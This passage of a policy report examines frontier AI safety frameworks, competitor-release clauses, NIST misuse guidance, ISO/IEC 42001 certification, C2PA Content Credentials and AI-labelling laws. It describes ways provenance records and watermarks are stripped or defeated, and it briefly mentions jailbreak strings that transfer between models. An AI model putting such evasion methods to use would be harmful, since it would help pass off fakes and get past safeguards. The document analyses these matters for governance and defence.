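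OpenAI's framework was put to a harder test in August 2026. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was pausing some work and slowing development of its forthcoming model Astra because it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited Astra and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as signs of growing risk. The same day, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs.

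On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level, and the company described stronger safeguards for its release.

Astra is probably the best evidence so far that a capability threshold can change what a company does, because OpenAI slowed a valuable product and accepted a substantial computing cost. But the 2025 framework had not specified the Critical safeguards, so OpenAI itself identified the danger, chose the safeguards and judged them sufficient while it was rewriting the framework.

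### When a rival releases without safeguards

The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's framework also added a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

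Anthropic's policy had contained a similar exception from the start, and Williams and Freund trace its history through the footnotes. In 2023, it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer on course to cause imminent global catastrophe. From 2024, it applied if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Before the 2026 version, Anthropic promised strong future safeguards that it could lower if rivals had weaker ones. It now promises more modest safeguards and says it will delay its most capable models to meet a higher standard if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards too.

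The simplest argument for such clauses is that one company's safeguards do little good if attackers can go elsewhere. If a rival releases an equally capable model that answers any question about making weapons, a careful company's filters will still inconvenience honest biologists, but anyone planning an attack can use the rival's model. The filters may stop a few careless attackers, but the benefit is much smaller than before the rival's release.

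Anthropic also argues that if careful companies pause and careless ones don't, the careless ones will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. One of its executives told *TIME*, in remarks quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The strength of this argument depends on whether Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes other companies safer. If it mostly makes them hurry, a pause would do more good than Anthropic suggests.

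Williams and Freund make a different argument, based on honesty. A company that must stop when its model crosses a threshold has a strong incentive to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. Since thresholds are vague and companies run the evaluations, they can often reach that conclusion. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they would rather a company admit that it is going ahead despite a high risk than maintain a promise it won't honour.

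Critics answer that a promise to use safeguards matters most when it is hard to keep, such as when a rival releases a model without them. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Anthropic could reply that its policy had always included the exception, but Williams and Freund say the company gave the impression that its pause commitment was binding and did not correct people who believed it was.

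Judging each relaxation separately also creates a problem. Suppose company A releases a dangerous model without safeguards. Company B then removes its own safeguards because attackers can already use A's model, and company C does the same. Neither B nor C has added much risk, so each could pass a test like OpenAI's third condition. But before B and C acted, persuading A to add safeguards would have solved the problem. Now all three companies have to add them, and each can cite the other two as a reason not to. OpenAI's fourth condition limits the damage, but not by much if the rival has almost no safeguards, because even a weak filter is more protective than none.

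Someone also has to establish what the rival has done. A company can see that a competitor has released a model, but it may not know how well the competitor's filters work or how closely it monitors its users. Anthropic concedes that it will often not know enough to tell whether its competitor commitments apply. An outside body with access to both companies could make the comparison more fairly, but neither clause requires one to do so. Outsiders could easily check only one of OpenAI's four conditions, the public acknowledgement.

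The clauses are hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which contain no exception for a rival's behaviour. A company is not supposed to develop or deploy a model if safeguards can't keep its risks below the threshold. A company could avoid this restriction by defining its threshold as the risk its model adds to what is already available, since the Seoul text lets thresholds take account of "other relevant risk factors". That would make the promise much weaker, because the amount of risk allowed would rise with every careless release by someone else.

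Competitor clauses can also strengthen safeguards. Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is much better than its own and would cost about the same or less to adopt. Williams and Freund encourage other companies to copy this promise, but they worry that rivals will instead cite Anthropic's revision to justify weakening their own promises, without adding anything like its Risk Reports.

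A company has less freedom to do so where the law requires a framework, as California and the European Union now do for some developers. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document for those legal duties. Its voluntary framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond the law. Those practices could most easily be relaxed under a competitor clause.

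## Misuse guidance from NIST and certification under ISO/IEC 42001

A company can rewrite its own safety framework whenever it is willing to face the criticism, but it has less control over a formal standard because other people write it.

The best-known international standards come from ISO and IEC. ISO's members are national standards bodies, one for each country. IEC has a similar structure for electrical and electronic technology, and the two run a joint committee on AI. National bodies send experts to write a draft, and many of these experts work for companies with a stake in the result. The national bodies then comment and vote on the draft, usually in more than one round. They aim for consensus, which means that no important group keeps opposing a substantial point, even if not everyone agrees.

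The process typically takes about three years. ISO then reviews each standard every five years, and IEC every three to twelve, as Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*. Frontier models change much faster. A committee that began work in July 2023, when GPT-4 was among the most powerful models, would have finished around the time OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level. ISO would first review the resulting standard in 2031.

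The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, can work faster because its guidelines don't need an international vote. It publishes a draft, invites comments and revises the text. According to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026), the agency planned to release its guidance on AI and cybersecurity one draft at a time because organisations were already adopting AI. NIST expected to publish the draft on AI agents by early autumn 2026 and to finish the guidance by 2027.

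### What NIST recommends against misuse

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as AI 800-1, covers only deliberate misuse. Besides weapons and cyberattacks, it includes sexual images of children and fake intimate pictures of real people, which most companies' safety frameworks leave out. The guidelines are voluntary and are mainly for the company that first develops a model. They set seven objectives, with 20 suggested practices for meeting them.

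The first objective is to identify how people might misuse a model, starting before the developer trains it. The developer looks at similar models already in use and forecasts what the new one will be able to do. It then writes threat profiles, each describing an attacker, the tasks the attacker must complete in sequence, which of those the model could help with, and the resulting harm. A criminal gang and a foreign state might both want a model that finds software flaws, but they would use it differently, so each needs its own profile. For each profile, the developer estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. NIST counts only the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools, including other models, already pose, so its baseline changes as new models are released, unlike the fixed baseline in OpenAI's framework.

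Next, the developer plans which safeguards each expected capability will require, what they will cost and what to do if they prove inadequate. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, and accepts that this may change if a model's expected benefits increase.

The third objective, protecting the model from theft, contains one of the firmest recommendations. If safety depends on keeping a model's weights secret, the company should develop the model only once it has sufficiently reduced the risk of theft. If that risk later rises, the company should change or halt development until the risk is under control.

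The fourth objective is measurement. Developers can start with cheap tests and move to more expensive ones if the results are unclear or worrying. Testers should try to get the model's best performance, and allow for any extra time or money a real attacker would have. NIST also recommends that red teams be independent of the developer and know at least as much about the system as an attacker would. If they attempt a harmless substitute for a dangerous task, the substitute should be at least as easy as the real task. Otherwise, their failure would be weak evidence that an attacker would fail too.

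Under the fifth objective, a company should gather evidence that its safeguards work and estimate the remaining risk before releasing a model. If that risk is too high, the company should consider delaying or limiting the release. It should also consider a margin of safety, because attackers will keep learning after testing ends. For open-weight models, NIST suggests offering access through the company's own servers before publishing the weights.

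The sixth objective is to watch for misuse after release and respond to it. Developers should prepare for incidents, offer bounties for reports of flaws, and promise not to sue or ban researchers who test models in good faith. The seventh is disclosure, which involves publishing regular reports and sharing verified incidents with other developers.

NIST suggests documents that would show whether a company had followed each practice. These are the main ones:

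| Objective | Suggested documentation |
|---|---|
| Identify misuse risks | Threat profiles, a risk assessment for each, and a comparison of earlier predictions with what happened |
| Plan | The reasons for choosing each safeguard, and steps to take if it falls short |
| Protect the model | A summary of security measures and of attempts to break through them |
| Measure | Test results, methods in enough detail to repeat them, and the red team's expertise, time and access |
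| Mitigate | A list of safeguards, evidence that they work, and the basis for the release decision |
| Monitor and respond | How the company detects misuse, who handles incidents, and its policy on outside research |
| Disclose | A public report, a summary of who receives further information, and the procedure for reporting incidents |

An outsider could check far more with this file than under the White House or Seoul commitments. For example, the red-team records would show whether the testers had two days or two months. But NIST doesn't ask companies to give anyone the whole file, and it sets no common limit on acceptable risk. A release decision is adequate if the risk falls within the organisation's own tolerance.

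Part of the reason is scientific. NIST acknowledges that few techniques exist for judging whether safeguards would work in real conditions, and that test results may not apply there. It also warns that a company may lack the expertise to imitate a serious attacker or be unable to do so safely. Some objectives may therefore be unachievable for now.

NIST also does not appear to have published a final version of the document. Its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, issued the first draft in July 2024 and the second in January 2025. According to NIST, the second draft took account of comments from more than 70 experts and added an appendix on evaluation. Also in January 2025, President Trump rescinded the executive order that had called for such guidelines and supplied the draft's definition of a dual-use model. Comments on the second draft closed on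 15 March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists the agency as processing them from that date. Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024), updated in March 2026, still describes the text as a draft.

### How certification under ISO/IEC 42001 works

ISO/IEC 42001, a process standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system. Companies can be certified under it, but not under AI 800-1.

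The organisation first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. It sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, assesses its AI systems against them and considers how those systems might affect people and society. It then chooses controls, or measures for managing the risks. The standard lists 38, and the organisation records in a statement of applicability which ones it uses and why it leaves out any others. It must also audit itself, review the results and correct failures.

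An outside certifier checks this system in two stages. Auditors first read the documents and judge whether the organisation is ready. They then interview staff and examine a sample of records to see whether people follow the procedures.

In November 2024, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, announced that it had received a certificate for four services: Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from Amazon and other developers; Amazon Q Business, an office assistant; Textract, which extracts text from documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. A year later, AWS passed its first surveillance audit, a shorter check that the system is still running, "with no findings", as Patil reports for AWS in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*. Certificates last three years, with a surveillance audit each year, according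 to Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* (2025), so AWS would need to renew in late 2027.

The certifier was Schellman Compliance. AWS's customer FAQ, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, says that an American accreditation body, ANAB, oversees Schellman and that other countries recognise its certificates through an international forum. This oversight matters because companies generally pay their own certifiers. Schellman has an independent committee to safeguard its impartiality and a public directory that shows whether a client's certificate is still valid.

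ISO and IEC added rules for certifiers in 2025. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) summarises them as covering competence, consistency and impartiality. Some of the rules keep certifiers from also acting as consultants. According to the *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) from NABCB, an Indian accreditation body, a certifier may teach a public course on AI management without creating a conflict of interest if it uses only generic, publicly available information.

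Readers of a certificate should check its scope first. ServiceNow, a business software company, has a certificate that covers only the management system behind its AI products and refers to a statement of applicability dated 22 August 2025. Without that statement, a customer can't tell which controls the company left out. A-LIGN (2025), another certifier, issued a certificate to the software company Automation Anywhere that covers products built on other companies' language models. The certificate concerns how Automation Anywhere manages those products, so it provides no evidence about how the models' developers trained them.

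Anthropic (2025) announced its own certificate in January 2025, also from Schellman. The announcement does not state the scope, but refers readers to the company's Trust Center for the certificate. In the public registry, Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives the standard's name and a date, 21 October 2025, but no scope or findings. Anthropic also lists the certificate on a support page about its commercial products, and has a separate page for consumer products. A member of the public would need the scope statement to find out whether the certificate covers the free version of Claude.

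### What a certificate leaves open

None of these certificates shows how well a model resists misuse. Suppose one company accepts safeguards that stop 90% of dangerous requests in a test, while another requires 99.9%. Both can satisfy their auditors if they run the test, record the results and act on any failure. Their certificates could look the same, even though the first company's model would let through 100 times as many dangerous requests.

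A company can also change its criteria. In May 2025, four months after announcing its certificate, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that its ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. If that decision fell within the certificate's scope, an auditor could ask whether the right people had approved and recorded it, but Anthropic would still decide whether the new standard was strict enough.

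Misuse by customers doesn't prove that a certificate was undeserved either. The attacks in Anthropic's September 2026 report took place after the company had been certified, but a management system is supposed to help a company detect and deal with such incidents, and Anthropic did disrupt them. An auditor would have more reason to worry if nobody at Anthropic had been responsible for investigating them.

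Certification is therefore most useful as evidence that someone has a duty and carries it out. This evidence especially helps customers choosing among small suppliers with no public record. It is less useful for open-weight models. Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that IBM's certificate covers the management system for its Granite models. However, IBM's procedures can't stop someone who has downloaded a model from removing its safeguards.

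### Company frameworks against older standards

Ziosi and colleagues, in a memo from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, looked for ways to combine the strengths of companies' safety frameworks with those of formal standards. They compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with standards for managing risk, including ISO 31000 and its adaptation to AI, ISO/IEC 23894. They did not examine ISO/IEC 42001 in detail. Their findings and recommendations follow the usual stages of risk management:

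| Stage | What company frameworks do well | What existing standards do well | Recommendation for a frontier AI standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Some provide for incident reports and outside testing | Make top management accountable, with separate oversight | Define when outside experts must take part and what companies may redact |
| Risk criteria | Set concrete capability thresholds | Base criteria on likelihood and severity | Justify each threshold and link it to both |
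| Identification | Focus on specific catastrophic risks | Search systematically for foreseeable risks | Define risk and its baseline, and explain how to find new risks |
| Analysis | Test models in depth when early signs warrant it | Combine several techniques and check existing controls | Explain how test results translate into real-world risk |
| Evaluation | Tie results to decisions such as stopping development | Assess risk before and after safeguards | Set out the options in advance and record how the company chose |
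| Treatment | Use specific safeguards, such as misuse filters | Require a justified plan and a check on remaining risk | Show that safeguards work and address the risk that remains |

The most serious weakness in the frameworks is probably that they don't link thresholds to risk. A company may call a model "High" for both biological weapons and cyberattacks, but Ziosi and colleagues found it unclear whether such levels represent equal danger. The two risks could differ greatly in how likely an attack is and how many people it would harm. If so, the company might put most of its effort into the smaller risk.

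Companies may have weighed this privately, and the memo's recommendations would require them to disclose more of their reasoning. A company could still choose a lenient threshold, but it would have to explain why.

### Standards for frontier models in 2026

Formal AI standards are still aimed mainly at narrow systems, so companies, governments and researchers have been developing their own guidance for frontier models. In a February 2026 survey, Ziosi and colleagues warned that this risked duplicated work and conflicting advice.

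The survey distinguishes three obstacles: a lack of scientific agreement, conflicts between frontier practice and established risk management, and failure to apply methods that experts already accept. A standards committee can do the most about the conflicts, by redrafting its standards. It can't settle by vote whether a biology test predicts what a novice could do in a laboratory, and it can't make a company use a method the company finds too expensive.

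European standards work has concentrated on other systems. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the regional counterparts of ISO and IEC, for standards to support the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. They missed the original deadline of April 2025. For frontier models, the EU has relied on a code of practice, which is quicker to write than a formal standard.

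### Flexible processes or fixed requirements

ISO/IEC 42001 and AI 800-1 both leave the acceptable level of risk to the company. The alternative is a performance standard, which sets a result that everyone must achieve. Aviation has one for catastrophic failures, which must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Ziosi and colleagues point out that this is about one failure in 114,155 years of continuous flying.

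Supporters of flexible standards can argue that nobody knows the right numerical threshold for AI misuse, and that a wrong one could stay in force for years after models had outgrown it, as they outgrew Anthropic's quick biology tests. Developers could also train their models to pass a fixed test. If a standard contained 1,000 harmful requests, a company could teach its model to refuse those and leave it vulnerable to others. Safeguards that suit a hosted model also may not suit an open-weight one.

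The main argument for fixed requirements is that a company can otherwise get the same certificate for less money by choosing lenient criteria. A common minimum would remove that advantage. It would also prevent a company from relaxing its criteria just before a valuable release, and let a certifier fail a badly protected model even if the paperwork was perfect.

Aviation's number would be very hard to copy, however. Testers would need about three billion attempts without a failure to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that something fails less than once in a billion attempts. Aircraft engineers can avoid this by combining the failure rates of separate parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. But a model's safeguards aren't independent when someone is attacking them. An attacker who gets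 past the model's refusal training can keep rewording the request until it also gets past the filter, then share the method with thousands of people.

A modest target gives limited protection. If testers make 1,000 independent attempts and all fail, they can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 0.3%. But if the rate were 0.3%, an attacker who also made 1,000 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

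A more practical standard might specify how much effort testers must make. It could require, for example, that ten specialists with full knowledge of the safeguards spend four weeks attempting tasks the developer has not seen, and that none of them succeeds. An outside body could change the tasks every few months without revising the standard, and developers could choose their own safeguards. NIST already recommends much of this for red teams, including independence, a clear goal and resources that match the attacker's. The hardest part would be agreeing on which attacker to match, since four weeks might be more than enough to imitate a fraudster but far too little to imitate a foreign intelligence service.

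## Content Credentials: a technical standard for labelling AI-made media

Content Credentials leave less to a company's judgment than NIST's guidelines or ISO/IEC 42001 do. They turn one principle, that people should be able to tell what AI made, into a file format exact enough for software to check. The format could help counter misuse that depends on passing off fakes as real, such as impersonation, forged evidence and propaganda.

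The specification is written by an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), where "provenance" means a file's origin and history. The coalition drew on two earlier projects, one from Adobe and one from the BBC and Microsoft, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). C2PA (2025) reports over 300 member organisations and individuals, and Google, Meta and Amazon take part. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a report for Microsoft, that the company's early work aimed to certify genuine news reports and that labelling AI output came later.

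### How a credential works

The technical name for a Content Credential is a manifest. Under version 2.3 of the specification, which C2PA (2026) published in January, an AI image gets one roughly as follows:

1. The generator writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the image. One of them must list actions, for example that the software created the picture.
2. Another compulsory assertion contains a cryptographic hash, a short code that software calculates from the file's data. Changing a single pixel produces a different code, so the hash ties the record to this particular file.
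3. The generator lists the assertions in a claim and signs it with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but nobody can forge it without the private one.
4. A certificate links the key to a named signer. C2PA keeps a trust list of the authorities whose certificates it accepts.
5. A validator, which is the software that a viewer or platform uses, recalculates the hash, checks the signature and traces the certificate back to the trust list.

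Altering the record invalidates its signature, and if the picture is altered, it no longer matches the hash. An honest editor avoids both problems by adding a new record that describes the change and lists the earlier version as an "ingredient". These records can form a history of the picture as it passes from generator to editor to publisher.

If every check succeeds, the viewer knows who signed the statements and that nobody has changed the protected data since. The statements could still be false. C2PA acknowledges this and leaves viewers to decide whether to trust the signer.

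### Where an image loses its record

Suppose someone uses a large company's image generator to make a picture of a hospital on fire, and plans to post it as news. The company signs the picture in its own data centre, which is much more secure than signing on a personal computer. The downloaded file carries a valid record.

A user can quickly remove the record by taking a screenshot, which copies the picture into a new file without the attached data. The record also often disappears when nobody is trying to hide it, because most ways of uploading an image strip it out, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

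Compression can invalidate a record that survives the upload. Platforms make smaller copies of a picture to save space and suit different screens. Viewers may not notice any difference, but the data have changed and the hash no longer matches. A platform could fix this by signing a new record of what it did to the picture, but C2PA acknowledges that social media platforms commonly show resized copies without one.

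A platform can also read a valid record and show the viewer nothing. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the standard's main promoters, acknowledged in Indicator's *Tech platforms promised to label AI content. They're not delivering* (2025) that platforms sometimes use the data only internally. In February 2026, Young and colleagues made an image with Content Credentials and compared how platforms displayed it. LinkedIn showed an icon automatically. In the examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, a label appeared after the user chose to declare the image AI-made, which someone posting a fake hospital fire is unlikely to do.

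### Finding the record again

Two techniques can reconnect a picture with its record. An invisible watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels that a detector can read but people can't see. It can carry an identification number that leads to a copy of the record stored online. A fingerprint is calculated by software from the picture's general appearance, without changing the picture, so a slightly compressed copy should give the same result. The software then searches a database for a match.

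If the hospital picture's watermark survives compression, the detector finds the original record, but the hash in it belongs to the original file and doesn't match the platform's smaller copy. The software can't determine whether the platform only shrank the picture or someone added more flames. Young and colleagues class this as a low-confidence result and suggest that public tools show only high-confidence ones, so an ordinary viewer may learn nothing even though the watermark survived.

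Their analysis shows how much depends on the hash. They listed 60 combinations of results from checking the record, the watermark and the fingerprint, and 20 gave high confidence. In 16 of those, the file still had its record and the hash matched. In the other four, a watermark led to a stored record whose hash matched the file. No fingerprint was enough by itself. (These are counts of possible outcomes, and some will be far more common than others.)

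Hiding uncertain results deprives people of useful information. Someone wondering whether a hospital has burned down would like to know that an AI generator probably made the picture, even if somebody resized it later. But a bare "AI" label can also discredit real photographs. An official who wants to dismiss a genuine photo of police violence could use an AI tool to erase a speck in the background. The tool would correctly record an AI edit, and a crude detector would make the photo look fake. Young and colleagues recommend showing which area changed and, where possible, a thumbnail of the original. A watermark alone can't carry that much detail, so viewers need the full record.

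Watermark detectors can miss a mark or find one that isn't there. Young and colleagues describe detection as probabilistic but don't give rates for either error. A single figure would mean little, because accuracy depends on how the image has been altered. Even a very low error rate can matter on a large platform. If a detector wrongly found a watermark in one of every 100,000 ordinary photos, a platform checking 100 million of them a day would mislabel 1,000.

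Deliberate removal is probably the bigger weakness. Young and colleagues cite research in which attackers removed watermarks almost perfectly, with little loss of image or sound quality. Fingerprinting adds nothing to the file that an attacker could remove. But two different pictures can have the same fingerprint, so they recommend that a person review possible matches.

When no mark survives, a platform can try an AI detector that looks for traces generators leave unintentionally. The Microsoft team speculates that accuracy could be around 95% for known generators if nobody is trying to fool the detector. Off-the-shelf detectors scored below 70% in research the team cites, and some attacks pushed the share of deepfakes caught below 30%. People will also be more inclined to believe a very good detector when it is wrong.

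### What platforms did with AI images

In May 2024, TikTok promised to read Content Credentials and automatically label AI images from other companies' tools, according to MacRumors' *TikTok Becomes First Social Network to Auto Label AI-Generated Content* (2024). Several other platforms also promised to label AI content.

Indicator tested these promises in 2025. Over three weeks, it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled content from its own AI tool but no other AI videos. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

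In a second audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, Mantzarlis (2026) created more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms.

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first audit, and Google was attaching records more consistently. Whether a picture got a label depended on the tool that made it, the device used to upload it and the platform.

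Some of the failures occurred because the image generator wrote one metadata format and the platform read another. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but Mantzarlis found that its Meta AI tool did not seem to attach Content Credentials. It used an older kind of metadata from IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, while OpenAI and Google used C2PA's format. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* explains that Instagram recognised some of the Meta AI images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

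Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the first audit's findings and said that labelling was a work in progress. The gains within five months partly support that claim, but they also suggest that much of the problem was a lack of effort. IPTC's managing director told Mantzarlis that the platforms had the talent to adopt C2PA "tomorrow" if they made it a priority. The audits were also a fairly easy test, since they used well-known generators whose makers had publicly backed labelling. Somebody trying to deceive people could choose a tool from a less cooperative maker.

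### What a missing or valid label means

An image without a label may be a real photograph, or an AI picture that lost its record or never had one. A missing label is therefore weak evidence that an image is real unless the platform labels most AI images. If 200 of every 1,000 images in a feed are AI-made and the platform labels a third of those, about 133 of the 933 unlabelled images are still AI-made. That is 14%, compared with 20% of the whole feed. If the platform labelled 95% of the AI-made images, about 1% of the unlabelled images would be AI-made.

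Even that figure would be too reassuring for a suspicious picture, because forgers can choose their tools. Anyone can download an open-weight image generator, run it on their own computer and leave the images unsigned. Young and colleagues expect that malicious content from such models won't carry marks, and that organised criminals and states will be able to defeat all three techniques.

A valid record can mislead too. Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) reports that months later, one validator from Adobe still showed the signature as valid while another company's tool showed it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. The specification makes checking for revoked certificates optional,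 partly to protect users' privacy.

Their security analysis found several other weaknesses:

- An attacker can replace the timestamp that shows when someone signed an image, without breaking the signature.
- A record can leave parts of a file unprotected. The team changed the location in a photo from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, and a validator displayed the false location without a warning.
- Records can expire. An image from an Arizona government trial passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

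C2PA has a certification scheme for products that create or check records, but Golaszewski and colleagues say it relies largely on companies' own reports and does not examine how a product works. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit involves more than that. C2PA answers that the scheme includes security requirements and allows for outside testing. Version 2.3 of the standard adopted some of the team's suggestions, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of the team's concerns. The team considers the idea promising but advises against relying on it yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures.

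A picture's watermark and its signed record can contradict each other, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out, so a watermark doesn't necessarily establish where a picture came from. For example, a picture might carry both an AI company's watermark and a valid record that describes it as a photograph. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends treating such a contradiction as a reason to look further. That would help a careful investigator, but someone who scrolls past a single badge wouldn't know the contradiction existed.

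Defenders of Content Credentials reply that critics are asking for something the standard doesn't promise. C2PA says the standard is "not a cure-all for misinformation" and presents it as a complement to fact-checking, forensic work and media literacy. The best argument for the standard is probably its original purpose, which is to certify what is real. A news agency that signs its photographs lets readers confirm where they came from, no matter how many forgers use generators that don't mark their output. Young and colleagues argue that if a politician dismisses a real photo as AI-made, only a digital signature on the original offers protection that people can trust.

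This works well for organisations with good equipment and a well-known name. But its goal is different from telling people what AI made, and it could hurt those who can't sign. A witness who films a massacre on a cheap phone has no credential, and if viewers come to expect one, they may doubt the video for that reason alone. Young and colleagues recognise this danger and call for research and public education so that people don't dismiss genuine material that lacks a record.

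### Marking as a legal duty

In 2023, AI companies promised the White House they would mark AI-made images and audio. Since August 2026, laws in the European Union and California have required many of them to do so.

| | EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | California AI Transparency Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must mark | Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text | Providers of image, video and audio generators with over one million monthly visitors or users |
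| Since when | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones | 2 August 2026 |
| What they must do | Add a machine-readable mark that makes AI output detectable | Add a hidden mark, offer users a visible one and provide a free detection tool |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | $5,000 per violation, with each day counting separately |

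Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that the EU had given older systems four extra months. That period ended on 2 December, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). On the same day, the EU banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, a harm that labels do little to prevent.

EU penalties can be far larger than California's. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could face an EU fine of up to €3 billion, while a single violation lasting a year would cost about $1.8 million under California's law. In California, the attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. The state also puts some pressure on a provider's business partners. A provider that knows a licensee has left out the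 required marks must revoke the licence within 96 hours, as the National Law Review notes.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice on marking, published on 10 June 2026. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* describes one part for providers and another for deployers, the people and businesses that use AI systems. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. According to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me*, companies that sign the code can use it to show compliance, which is useful because several national authorities will interpret the law and may disagree.

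Text is the hardest medium to label. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic has explained how it will mark Claude's text. But paraphrasing can defeat every text watermark, according to Young and colleagues, and detectors do worse on short passages. C2PA's format now supports plain text files, although copying a paragraph into an email would normally leave the file's record behind.

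California's law also requires marks to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. Young and colleagues say that no current method achieves this. The law's requirement for a free public detector may even make removal easier, because an attacker can keep altering an image until the detector no longer finds the mark. The Microsoft team therefore recommends extra protection, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before a watermark detector is made public.

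Early evidence on compliance is discouraging. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, October 2026) describes a study of Facebook and Instagram ads conducted by Resemble AI, which sells detection software. The company's detector flagged 3,379 files as containing AI media, about one in eleven of the files it checked from 509 brands, and only two of the flagged files disclosed it. The detector surely made some mistakes, but even if half its flags were wrong, the disclosure rate would be about 0.1%. Many of the ads may have been made with older systems that the EU did not yet require to mark their output.

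Marks that only machines can read won't necessarily help viewers. Ball (2026) argues in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that a provider can fully comply with Article 50(2) while someone who receives the image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. The EU's separate duty to label deepfakes answers part of this objection, but fraudsters will ignore that duty.

California will go further on 1 January 2027, when large online platforms must check users' posts for provenance data, keep it where technically feasible and show it to viewers. From 2028, camera makers will have to let users add such data. The platform rule addresses the stages at which the hospital picture lost its record. But it covers any widely adopted specification from an established standards body, and Young and colleagues worry that this includes unsigned metadata, which anyone can edit. Showing unsigned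 data would help platforms label more AI images, including those from Meta AI, but it would also make it easy for forgers to get a false history displayed.

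## How companies share information about misuse, and the limits antitrust law sets

A label can warn people that a picture is fake, but it doesn't stop the person who made it. If an AI company bans a fraudster, the fraudster can open an account with a competitor the same day, and the competitor won't know about the ban unless someone tells it.

A jailbreak, or a prompt that gets a model to answer requests it should refuse, often works on other companies' models too, because developers train their models on similar text and teach them to refuse in similar ways. In 2023, Andy Zou of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues used open-weight models to find strings of text that also got ChatGPT to answer harmful requests. If a company finds a jailbreak and fixes only its own model, attackers can still try it elsewhere.

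### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

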